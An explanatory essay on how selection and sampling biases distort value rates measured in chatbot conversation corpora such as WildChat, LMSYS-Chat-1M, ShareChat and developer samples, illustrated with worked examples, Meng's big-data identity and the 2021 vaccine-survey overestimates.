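# Sampling and Selection Biases in Datasets of Real Chatbot Conversations

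## What conversation logs are and how values are counted in them

A log corpus is a dataset of real conversations between people and a chatbot, as opposed to test prompts that researchers wrote. Researchers use these corpora to learn what people ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and how the models answer. Some also study the values expressed in the answers, such as honesty or warmth. They usually measure a value rate, which is the share of conversations in which a labeller marks the model's replies as expressing a given value.

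Researchers can compute a value rate with little more than a corpus and a second language model to label it, but it is much harder to say what the rate describes. Nobody has a random sample of all chatbot conversations. A conversation enters a corpus because someone found a certain website, accepted its terms or posted a link, and such conversations differ from the ones left out. Selection bias is the error that arises when a conversation's chance of being in the corpus is correlated with what the study measures. Its size depends on the target population, which is the full set of conversations, messages or users that the estimate should describe.

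### The main corpora

Much of the public research uses WildChat. Its makers offered free chatbots running OpenAI's GPT models on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service for small AI applications, to users who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. According to Ai2, the research institute that publishes the corpus, users needed no account, and the conversations run from 9 April 2023 to 30 April 2024. The original release contains about a million conversations. Each comes with timestamps, a country and a hashed (scrambled) IP address, which can be used to distinguish users, though imperfectly.

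*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) dates the conversations in an extension, WildChat-4.8M, from 9 March 2023, a month before Ai2's start date, to 31 July 2025. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,743,336 conversations in the full corpus, while *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists a public release of 3,199,860. The figures in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* add up to the smaller number. An estimate "from WildChat" may therefore rest on the original dataset, the full extension or the extension's public release.

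WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both came from research interfaces, which are free public chatbots that researchers run to collect data or compare models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered LMSYS-Chat-1M on their own website between April and August 2023. It contains one million conversations with 25 models, from 210,479 network addresses. Visitors did not have to register, and they consented by accepting the terms of use. They could talk to one model, compare two randomly chosen anonymous models, or compare two of their own choosing. Each record holds an ID, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the output of a moderation classifier, which flags messages as sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe. The records include no date or user identifier, so an analyst cannot follow one person across conversations or see whether a rate changed over the five months.

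Two other corpora consist of conversations that users chose to share afterwards. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users selected and shared through a Chrome browser extension, according to Karnam and colleagues. Yan and colleagues report its size as 94,145 conversations. Their own corpus, ShareChat, draws on the public links that users can create in five products (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude). They searched the Internet Archive for web addresses matching the pattern of these links and saved the pages. ShareChat contains 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, of which 102,740 come from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. The fields vary by product. For instance, the Claude and Perplexity records do not include the version of the model that wrote the reply.

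Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people to request their own ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The donated histories contain 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, which the researchers do not share with third parties.

Developers can sample their own traffic, and here outsiders see totals but no text. The best-documented system is Anthropic's, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced with a sample of a million conversations from the free and individual paid tiers of Claude.ai. Claude itself reads the conversations and sorts them into groups, and the system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations in it. Three later uses of the system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, matter here:

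- Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, sampled 700,000 conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025 and published the frequency of each value they found.
- Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations, which the news site The Decoder dates to two weeks in May 2026.
- Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by three outside groups, each on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The company released the aggregate results.

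Microsoft's equivalent comes from Bing Copilot conversations between January and September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson drew one sample of about 1,000 conversations a day (175,061 in all) and a second containing every conversation that 11,905 users had over six months. They could not release either sample.

### From a log entry to a rate

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her sister wants to borrow 8,000 euros to open a café, and asks whether she should lend it. The model replies that the sister's plan leaves out rent, that the woman should lend only what she can afford to lose, and that telling her sister this openly will do less harm than making up an excuse. The log stores this text with a date and the model's name, but no labels for values yet. A corpus like WildChat also stores a hashed IP address and a country.

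Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. They judge this from the text alone and make no claim about what goes on inside the model. First, a small model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) places each conversation on a four-level scale, from questions with one right answer, such as a capital city, to questions like whether to change careers. They keep only conversations in the top two levels, which would include the café conversation. In their sample, this left 308,210 conversations, or 44.0%.

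A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then receives the transcript with instructions to look for places where the AI endorses the user's values and helps achieve them, values the AI promotes through its own choices and framing, considerations the user had not raised, and requests the AI redirects. It names each value in one to four words, or writes "none". For the café conversation it might return "honesty, financial prudence, family harmony". The system drops labels that occur in only one or a few conversations and counts the rest.

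Suppose a corpus has 1,000 conversations, 440 pass the filter, and 66 of those carry the label "honesty". The value rate is 66/440, or 15%. As a share of all 1,000 conversations, it is 6.6%. Both are legitimate, and published figures mix denominators. Huang and colleagues report single values as shares of subjective conversations, but broad families of values as shares of all value mentions. Their rate for transparency, for example, is 17.4% of subjective conversations, which would be about 7.7% of everything they sampled if the filter removed no conversations expressing that value.

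The wording of the labelling prompt matters at least as much. Huang and colleagues published results from running their prompts on two WildChat conversations. In one, a user asks for shorter titles for a web shop that sells artificial food. The filter classed this conversation as subjective, and the labeller found helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A stricter prompt, which counts only values the model states outright, returned "none". In the other, a user demands proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and the model keeps referring the user to scholars. Both prompts found "epistemic humility" and "deference to expertise". Switching to the stricter prompt could therefore sharply lower the measured rate of clarity or efficiency while barely changing the rate of humility.

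For its 2026 study, Anthropic replaced free labelling with a checklist. Staff merged the 3,307 value names from *Values in the Wild* into 339, and Claude marked each one as present or absent in every conversation. A labeller that writes freely names about four values per conversation and probably leaves out less striking ones that a checklist would make it consider. Rates from the two designs are therefore not comparable, even for a value with the same name.

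Six reviewers checked Huang and colleagues' method on 80 conversations and accepted the value labels in 98.8% of cases, or all but one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers were judging labels they had already been shown, nobody measured whether they agreed with one another, and the sample included only conversations that users had submitted as feedback. *Values in the Wild* also leaves open whether a model that writes a prayer at a user's request has expressed religious devotion, though under the definition above it has. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tested a different value labeller and found that its labels tracked human ratings. But it also points out that people agree only moderately among themselves about which values a text expresses, and no labeller can do much better than that.

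Requiring the labeller to answer for every conversation can also produce unfounded labels. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of asking Claude about users' attitudes to running. Claude will assign an attitude to everyone, and may conclude that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running because reading is a stationary activity. The remedy is an explicit "not applicable" option. *Values in the Wild* had one, though the labeller found AI values in all but 1.4% of conversations.

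Nobody can read the underlying text in a developer's sample to catch such mistakes, so Anthropic had its outside partners try their questions first on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. But selection can distort the labels as well as the count. Because WildChat leans toward casual and creative use, some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic.

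### Where conversations are lost or gained

Suppose the labels in the invented corpus are perfect, and 100 of the 440 subjective conversations are requests for personal advice. Of these, 40 have the honesty label, as do 26 of the other 340. If half of the advice conversations never reach the corpus, 46 of the remaining 390 conversations have the label, and the value rate drops from 15% to 11.8% even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. If half of all conversations were missing regardless of topic, the expected rate would still be 15%.

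The general rule is short. Let π be a conversation's chance of ending up in the corpus, and let y be 1 if it carries the label and 0 if it does not. In a large corpus, the observed rate differs from the true one by approximately

Cov(π, y) / mean(π),

the covariance of the two across the target population, divided by the average chance of inclusion. The number of conversations does not appear in the formula. A corpus of five million has the same bias as one of fifty thousand if people and filters select in the same way.

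A conversation has to pass five stages, and its chances of passing each one multiply together. If advice conversations are half as likely as others to pass each of two stages, only a quarter remain, and the illustrative rate falls to 36 out of 365, or 9.9%.

1. Who adopts the service. Someone with a question about a family loan will probably ask whatever chatbot is already on their phone, and may never hear of a demo on Hugging Face, whose visitors, by Ai2's own account, are mostly developers and people connected to the IT sector. This changes the task mix, the shares of a corpus taken up by each kind of request, and many values come up mainly in certain tasks.

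2. Who consents or shares. Users of a research interface know that others may read what they type, and some will leave the sister and the money out of it. Karnam and colleagues call this the observer effect. Yan and colleagues argue that links shared afterwards avoid it, since the conversation took place before anyone decided to publish it. That is right as far as it goes, but people presumably share the replies they find funny, impressive or outrageous, and values that make a reply worth sharing will then be too common. Donation has a threshold as well: Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so light users and whatever they ask about are missing.

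3. What the service logs. A log covers one set of products and interfaces. Microsoft's sample has only the English-language interface, and Anthropic's 2026 pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so values that go with office work may be too rare in it. Logging can also add conversations that nobody typed. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes late in WildChat-4.8M from scripted traffic, requests that a program sends or that repeat one template, here for jobs such as translation. Those inflate the denominator and seldom give the model occasion to express anything beyond competence.

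4. What the publisher removes before release. Zheng and colleagues tried to take out whole conversations that contained personal information, whereas Yan and colleagues masked the details and kept the rest. If the woman gives her sister's full name, her conversation disappears under the first rule and survives under the second, and the first rule will tend to thin out exactly the personal exchanges in which models give advice. Developers' minimum group sizes hide rare values altogether.

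5. What the analyst drops or oversamples. The subjectivity filter in *Values in the Wild* discarded 56% of the sample, which raises the rate of any value that occurs mostly in subjective conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped about 677,000 WildChat conversations from addresses that looked like shared networks, and then set aside everything from September 2024 onward to avoid the bulk of the scripts. Anthropic's 2026 sample works in the opposite direction. It takes roughly 5,000 conversations for every pairing of three models and 20 languages, so a conversation in one of the less common languages had a far better chance of selection than one in English. That is a sensible way to compare languages, but an average over the whole sample would give each language equal weight, which real traffic does not.

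## Deciding which population and unit the estimate describes

Which values a model typically expresses depends on the unit and population being described. The unit may be a reply, a conversation or a person, and how often a value appears can differ by product, period and kind of request. A plain average over a corpus gives every row equal weight and describes the population in that corpus, so an analyst who reports one has chosen a unit and a population, even if unintentionally.

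### How the unit changes the rate

In an invented example, four people use the same chatbot for a week, and a perfect labeller marks every reply that expresses warmth. A conversation counts as warm if it contains at least one such reply. Ana asks once how to comfort a grieving friend. Boris talks late into the night about his divorce and asks for a recipe on another day. Chen debugs code, and Dora looks up two facts.

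| User | Conversations | Warm conversations | Replies | Warm replies | User's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 100% |
| Boris | 2 | 1 | 100 | 54 | 50% |
| Chen | 20 | 2 | 90 | 3 | 10% |
| Dora | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 25 | 4 | 200 | 60 | |

The rate depends on the unit counted, even though the model's behavior is the same in every calculation. If each reply counts equally, the rate is 60/200, or 30%. If each conversation counts equally, it is 4/25, or 16%, because Chen supplies most of the conversations. If each user counts equally, it is the average of the last column, 40%. One could also report that three of the four users, or 75%, encountered warmth at least once.

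The 75% also depends on how long a period the logs cover. Over a month, Dora might well get a warm reply too, even if the other rates stayed the same. Conversation labels have a similar weakness, since a conversation with fifty replies has far more chances to get the label than one with two.

Real logs are at least as lopsided. In WildChat, Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of the 2.6 million users (counted by network address) had a single conversation, and about 99% had fewer than ten. The remaining 5% or so must therefore have produced close to half of all the conversations. This small group affects a rate per conversation about as much as everyone else combined, but has little effect on a rate per user.

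The two Bing Copilot samples that Hicke and Tomlinson drew from the same six months show how much the sampling unit matters. The sample of individual conversations averages 4.6 messages per conversation. The sample of users averages 6.0 because it greatly over-represents frequent users, with about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49 and about 250 more for 50 or more. When Hicke and Tomlinson compare groups of users, they average within each day, then across each person's days, then across people, so a day with thirty conversations counts as much as a day with one. The sample of conversations also over-represents quiet days, because it includes about the same number of conversations from each day.

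OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports estimates as shares of both users and messages. About 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Quoting the user figures as shares of messages would therefore overstate the message rate by a factor of seven for psychosis or mania and five for emotional attachment. The figures for suicidal thoughts or plans, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, differ in definition as well as unit, because only the message figure includes implicit signs.

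### Matching the target to the question

Someone who wants to know what a typical user experiences should count each user once, for example when asking whether most people who use a chatbot get flattered by it. But a light user's rate is based on few conversations, and Ana's 100% comes from just one. This noise mostly averages out over many users, but it still distorts the spread of rates across users. The table shows that a quarter of users got warmth in every conversation they had that week, which doesn't establish that they get it every time they talk to the model.

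An estimate of total exposure, such as how much moralising a model produces overall, should count heavy use in full. The unit should be the conversation or, if the model's behaviour changes as a conversation goes on, preferably the message. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. The model may correctly mention a suicide hotline at the first sign of trouble but respond worse many messages later. A corpus of short conversations will contain few of those late replies, whichever unit the analyst picks. Karnam and colleagues report an average of 6 turns per conversation in their donated ChatGPT histories and 2.6 among comparably active WildChat users.

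Questions about risk usually need a smaller population. Huang and colleagues found that Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0% of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy. Values such as harm prevention tend to appear at those moments, so their overall rate depends heavily on how often people make such requests. To measure how the model responds to these requests, the analyst has to use only them as the denominator. If users made fewer of them, the overall rate of harm prevention would fall, but the rate within the subset would stay the same.

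The subset needs a definition, because ordinary risky conversations differ from the hardest ones. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesirable responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. On a test set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult cases, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, an 89% drop in undesirable ones. Both figures can be right because they describe different sets of conversations. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, and the size of the improvement does not either.

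Finally, the description of the target population should specify the product, plans, dates and models it covers. *Values in the Wild*, for instance, reports a 17.4% rate for transparency in subjective conversations on two Claude.ai plans during a single week, when about nine in ten of the sampled conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The statement "Claude expresses transparency 17.4% of the time" is much broader, because it also covers business customers, factual questions and models that did not yet exist.

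Even datasets from one company can cover different populations and use different units. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, gives shares of messages on individual ChatGPT plans. OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical uses because it leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* gives shares of adult users who were active in the week before each month began. Neither set of shares is measured in conversations, so an analyst would need to know how many messages or conversations each group produces before using either to correct a rate per conversation.

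### Wrong mix and selection within groups

With a target in hand, one can split the error of an estimate into two parts. Divide the conversations into groups t, such as kinds of task. Let sₜ be the group's share of the sample and wₜ its share of the target population, and let vₜ(sample) and vₜ(target) be the value rates within the group. The sample's overall rate is Σ sₜ·vₜ(sample), and the rate we want is Σ wₜ·vₜ(target). Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract Σ wₜ·vₜ(sample), and the error becomes

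Σ (sₜ − wₜ)·vₜ(sample) + Σ wₜ·(vₜ(sample) − vₜ(target)).

The sum on the left is the error from having too much of some groups in the sample and too little of others. The sum on the right is the error from selection within groups, as when the advice conversations in the sample differ from those outside it.

In an invented example, 20% of conversations in the target population ask for personal advice, and 50% of those get a warm reply. Of the other 80%, 5% get a warm reply, so the true rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. In the sample, only 10% of conversations ask for advice, and just 40% of those get a warm reply, perhaps because people keep their most painful problems off a public research site. The rate for the other conversations is still 5%. The overall sample rate is 8.5%, which is 5.5 points too low. The wrong mix accounts for 3.5 of those points and selection within the advice group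 for 2.

Reweighting, which gives each group its target share, removes the 3.5 points and raises the estimate to 12%. It can't remove the other 2 points, because it only gives more weight to the advice conversations in the sample, and we can't tell from those that the missing ones were warmer.

Weighting can even make an estimate worse. Suppose users choose which conversations to publish and prefer touching ones, so that 70% of the advice conversations in the sample are warm. The raw rate is then 11.5%, which is only 2.5 points too low, because the sample has too few advice conversations but too many warm ones, and these errors partly cancel. Weighting to correct only the first error gives 18%, which is 4 points too high.

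Weighting can correct some of the selection within a group if the analyst can identify suitable finer groups. For example, if the sample has too few conversations about grief, the analyst can split "advice" into grief, money and work, then weight each to its share of the target population. This requires someone to have measured those shares. The sample must also contain at least some conversations about grief, since a group that is absent from the sample has no sample rate to reweight.

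### What a small correlation does to a large corpus

As the covariance formula in the previous section implies, a large corpus offers no protection against either kind of error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed this in an identity that has become the standard way of thinking about the problem. It replaces the formula's chance of inclusion with what actually happened to each conversation. Let R be 1 if a conversation is in the corpus and 0 if it is not, let y mark the label as before, and let f be the fraction of the population that the corpus contains. The error is then exactly Cov(R, y)/f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)). Substituting gives

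error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between inclusion and the label, and σ is the standard deviation of the label. For a true rate p, σ is √(p(1−p)).

An illustrative corpus contains one million conversations from a population of one billion, with a true value rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.005. Then f is 0.001, the middle factor is √999, or about 31.6, and σ is about 0.218. The error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.218 = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The estimated rate is therefore 8.4%, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.05 percentage points either side, so the true rate falls far outside it.

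The effective sample size expresses the same damage in another way. It is the size of the simple random sample that would do equally well, judged by average squared error. A random sample of m conversations has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

m = f / ((1−f)·ρ²),

which in this case is about 40. One million conversations tell us as much about the overall rate as 40 drawn at random.

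Here, a correlation of only 0.005 requires a considerable imbalance: conversations with the value must be about 1.75 times as likely to enter the corpus as those without it. That is not implausible for a value tied to a few kinds of task. In Meng's own application, a correlation of the same size reflects a milder imbalance. Meng compared a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election with the actual result and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. If all the polls together reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, Trump supporters would have been roughly a tenth less likely to respond, and the effective sample size would be about 400.

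For conversation logs it is therefore easier to think in terms of relative chances of inclusion. If conversations with the value were only 10% more likely to enter the illustrative corpus, the estimate would be 5.5%. That error may be tolerable, but the effective sample size would still be only about 2,100 out of a million conversations. With the 1.75-fold imbalance, a corpus of 10,000 conversations would also be expected to give 8.4%, with an interval of about half a point either side. The larger corpus has the same expected error, but its interval is a tenth as wide. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

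Nobody can calculate ρ from a corpus alone, because every conversation in it has R = 1. Researchers have to either know the true rate or borrow a plausible correlation from a similar case where the true rate is known. Elections and the 2021 vaccination campaign provide such cases.

### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with the official count of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 respondents every two weeks, and the Axios-Ipsos panel had about 1,000 per wave. In May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. The Axios-Ipsos panel was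 about 4 points off by mid-May, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. For estimating the national rate in April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Both parts of the error are visible in these surveys. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and even after its other adjustments, it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. They were less likely to be vaccinated, so part of the overestimate came from the wrong mix of respondents. Household Pulse weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. The most likely explanation is that within groups of the same education and race, vaccinated people were more willing to respond, or that the sample differed from the population in something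 the weights left out, such as political allegiance.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, object to an earlier version of this analysis that put the survey's effective sample size at 20. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they built it to detect changes and compare places, and Meng's identity concerns only a population's average. Twenty people cannot rank fifty states, and in the paper's simulations, matching the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst days, and 15,000 or more by the summer.

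A biased sample can estimate differences better than levels, because a bias that affects both sides equally drops out when one subtracts. The findings of Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, largely support this. For the Facebook survey, they calculated a median effective sample size of 15 for the level of vaccination in the United States and 10,113 for the change from one week to the next. The survey also did better on the gap between women and men (1,999, against 7 for the level in that analysis), although it put the gap at 5 points when the official figure was 7.

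But small errors in measuring change can add up. The median weekly error was 0.7 points, and fourteen weekly errors of that size in the same direction would total about ten points. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. Similarly, a log corpus may show fairly well whether a value became more common from one month to the next, but still be a poor guide to how much it has risen over two years. In a comparison of two models, the bias cancels only if similar people brought similar requests to both.

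Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the identity assumes the recorded answers are true. This matters more for value rates than for vaccination rates, because people generally know whether they have had an injection, while a language model that labels values makes mistakes. If it wrongly finds a value in 2% of the conversations that lack it, a true rate of 5% becomes a measured rate of 6.9%, even in a complete log of the whole population, which has no selection bias.

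## Comparing the users of research interfaces with those of commercial products

An analyst can often guess the direction of a selection bias by finding out who used the service and why. If many users came to write fiction, for example, the values that models express in fiction will be too common in the dataset. But the evidence about users is patchy, because research interfaces collect almost nothing about their visitors, and developers of commercial products know more but publish only totals.

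### What brings people to each service

WildChat offered free use of GPT-4 when OpenAI reserved that model for paying ChatGPT subscribers. It would suit people who wanted to avoid the fee and, because it required no account, people who didn't want their name attached to what they typed. Ai2 warns that this anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a site that required registration.

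Anonymity can't fully explain what people typed there, though. Neither dataset's site required registration, but OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, according to figures that Yan and colleagues quote from the WildChat paper.

Many of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations come from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where people compare models and vote for the better answer. Judging from the site's design, someone who wants to tell two models apart probably has a reason to ask a riddle or a hard coding question, and little reason to stay once one of them has failed. LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations are short, averaging 2.0 turns, but WildChat's average 1.6, so short conversations aren't unique to people comparing models.

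People with a chatbot on their phone use it for whatever comes up during the day. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report on Claude use found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and that requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Someone who can't sleep is unlikely to look for a demo on Hugging Face, so a research interface probably misses many such requests.

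With a company account, the employer chooses and pays for the product, and staff have reason to take private matters elsewhere. An API, or application programming interface, lets software send requests to a model directly. The account holder is often a developer, and the people who read the replies may not know which model wrote them.

### Frequent and occasional users of Bing Copilot and WildChat

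Hicke and Tomlinson made the most direct comparison between a research interface and a commercial product, using WildChat-4.8M and Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine. To find new Copilot users, they excluded everyone who had a conversation between January and March 2024. They then grouped the 11,905 users in their sample by how many days they used the chatbot from April to September: 1 to 10 (low activity), 11 to 25 (middle) or 26 and over (high). For WildChat, they treated each hashed IP address as a user and applied the same thresholds. GPT-4o-mini labelled every conversation with one of nine intents, such as looking up a fact or generating text, and one of thirty domains, such as travel or programming.

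The more active Copilot users had more conversations per day, sent more messages in each and wrote longer sentences. The labelling model also judged that they completed more of their tasks, but this result is weak. When the two researchers checked the completion labels on WildChat conversations, they agreed on only 62% of them, and the label seemed mostly to reflect whether the user had a concrete task.

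Users who became highly active differed from the others in these habits even in their early conversations, and changed little with practice. The differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as the changes within a user's own history. The early conversations of heavy users are therefore a poor substitute for those of people who tried the chatbot twice and left.

In WildChat, by contrast, users' activity level made little difference. Users active on a single day had fewer and shorter conversations than the rest, but there was no other clear pattern. Even the low-activity group did a notable amount of programming and fiction writing. The table gives selected domains as percentages of conversations.

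| Domain | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity | WildChat, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and scripting | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 14.9 |
| Health and medicine | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Home and auto | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

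To compare all the categories at once, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of shares P and Q, let M be their average in each category. The divergence is

½ Σ P·ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·ln(Q/M),

which is 0 when the two sets are identical and about 0.69 when they have no category in common. They report that WildChat differs from low-activity Copilot users by 0.34 on intent and 0.28 on domain, but from high-activity users by only 0.26 and 0.19. These numbers appear to be square roots of the divergence, a form that some statistical software returns by default. Applied to the published domain shares of the two low-activity groups, the formula gives about 0.08, and the square root of that is about 0.29. The order is the same either way, but the contrast is sharper without the square root: 0.28 and 0.19 become 0.078 and 0.036, so on domain WildChat is less than half as far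 from the high-activity users.

The researchers conclude that WildChat over-represents "power" users. Its users do resemble such users, but frequent use can't explain the whole difference between WildChat and Copilot. Under any weighting of the Copilot activity groups, programming makes up at most 8.9% of conversations and creative writing at most 6.4%, and both shares are far higher in WildChat. Creative writing also becomes more common as user activity increases in Copilot, but less common in WildChat. Creative writing accounts for more than two-fifths of the domain divergence between the two low-activity groups, and programming for about a seventh. WildChat evidently attracted people who wanted to write stories, in addition to the developers Ai2 mentions, though some of the writing may come from repeated templates, which the comparison did not remove.

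Anthropic says that public datasets lean towards casual use, while Hicke and Tomlinson find WildChat unusually professional and creative. Their different points of comparison help to explain this apparent contradiction. Anthropic is presumably comparing public datasets with Claude's traffic, a large share of which is work, and WildChat contains so much fiction that it looks casual beside that. It looks specialised next to a search engine's chatbot, where people ask about flights and faulty printers. The direction of WildChat's bias therefore depends on the population it is compared with, which an analyst has to name.

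The effect on a value rate can be large. Suppose a model expresses imagination in 60% of creative-writing conversations and 5% of all others, regardless of the user group. With the creative-writing shares in the table, its value rate would be 6.9% among low-activity Copilot users, 8.5% among high-activity ones and 16.9% among low-activity WildChat users.

Several features of the comparison limit how far it generalises. WildChat counts a person whose IP address changes as several users, so its low-activity group probably includes conversations from heavy users. This could explain why activity seems to matter so little in WildChat, but not the high overall shares of programming and fiction, which don't depend on linking conversations to people. The datasets also differ in language and period, since the Copilot sample covers only the English-language interface in 2024.

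Bing Copilot is an unusual benchmark because people who open a chatbot from a search page can be expected to search. Near the end of the study, looking up information still made up 49.2% of its conversations, compared with 16.6% in WildChat, while generating text made up 11.6%, compared with 55.3%. The study shows convincingly that WildChat differs from one mainstream product in 2024, but the gap from ChatGPT or Claude could be larger or smaller, and could involve different tasks.

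### The people in OpenAI's consumer samples

ChatGPT is a better candidate for a typical chatbot because so many people use it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, describes the study's sample as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. All the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans, so the study leaves out logged-out users and those on business plans.

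ChatGPT's early users were disproportionately men. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, typically feminine names made up 37% of the names that could be classified in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. OpenAI concludes that adoption has come to resemble the general adult population, but first names are weak evidence for that. They don't show whether users match other adults in education, income or occupation, and the figures exclude everyone whose name isn't typical of one gender. The change matters for older corpora because WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both began in 2023, when ChatGPT's own users were still mostly men. Even a perfect sample of ChatGPT users from that time would not represent today's users.

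The October 2026 update of OpenAI's Signals data covers July 2024 to September 2026 and the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. As in the 2025 study, OpenAI infers users' gender from first names instead of asking for it. The age figures are shares of messages, not of users, and include only messages from people who gave their age.

According to OpenAI's February 2026 report on Signals, the data exclude users who gave an age under 18 and those who opted out of having their data used for training. Minors who gave no age, or a false one, may remain. The effect of the opt-outs is harder to guess, but people who discuss their health or their marriage with a chatbot seem more likely to opt out. If they do, replies expressing care or discretion will be underrepresented in the sample. According to its methodology page, OpenAI also removes deleted content, which could have a similar effect.

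According to the same page, *How People Use ChatGPT* drew conversations at random and took one message from each, whereas Signals samples messages uniformly. Signals therefore gives long conversations more weight, so its topic shares can differ from the earlier study's even for the same users and months.

Neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M records users' age or gender, so researchers cannot make the same demographic comparison for them. They can compare the tasks in each corpus with those in ChatGPT conversations, but this reveals little about who the users are. A question about a rash might come from a teenager, a parent or a nurse, and a model may well express different values in its response to each.

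### What people choose to share

Users choose individual conversations to share, so ShareChat can differ from ordinary use even if the people in it are typical. Yan and colleagues expect users to share exchanges they consider appropriate or valuable. Posting adds a second selection step, because someone has to put the link where the Internet Archive will pick it up. Many links appear on X, Reddit or Discord.

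ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations can be roughly compared with OpenAI's consumer figures, because both studies sort messages into broad topics with similar names. Seeking information accounts for 34.2% of messages in the shared ChatGPT conversations, against 21.3% in the consumer sample that *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes. Writing accounts for only 10% or 11%, against 28.1%. This may be because people post surprising answers for others to read but have little reason to publish a draft email.

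The comparison is imperfect, partly because the two studies used different classifiers. Yan and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels on 82% of 100 English test messages. Their category for other or unclear messages is also large, at 19.0% across the five products, and may include some writing. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole excess of information-seeking.

Yan and colleagues attribute ShareChat's low rate of toxic messages to self-selection. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 2.9% of ShareChat's user messages, less than half the WildChat rate. But that is almost the same as the 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users weren't choosing what to publish. The gap between ShareChat and WildChat may therefore have more to do with WildChat than with sharing. Yan and colleagues also took the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M rates from an earlier paper, and OpenAI may have changed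 the classifier since.

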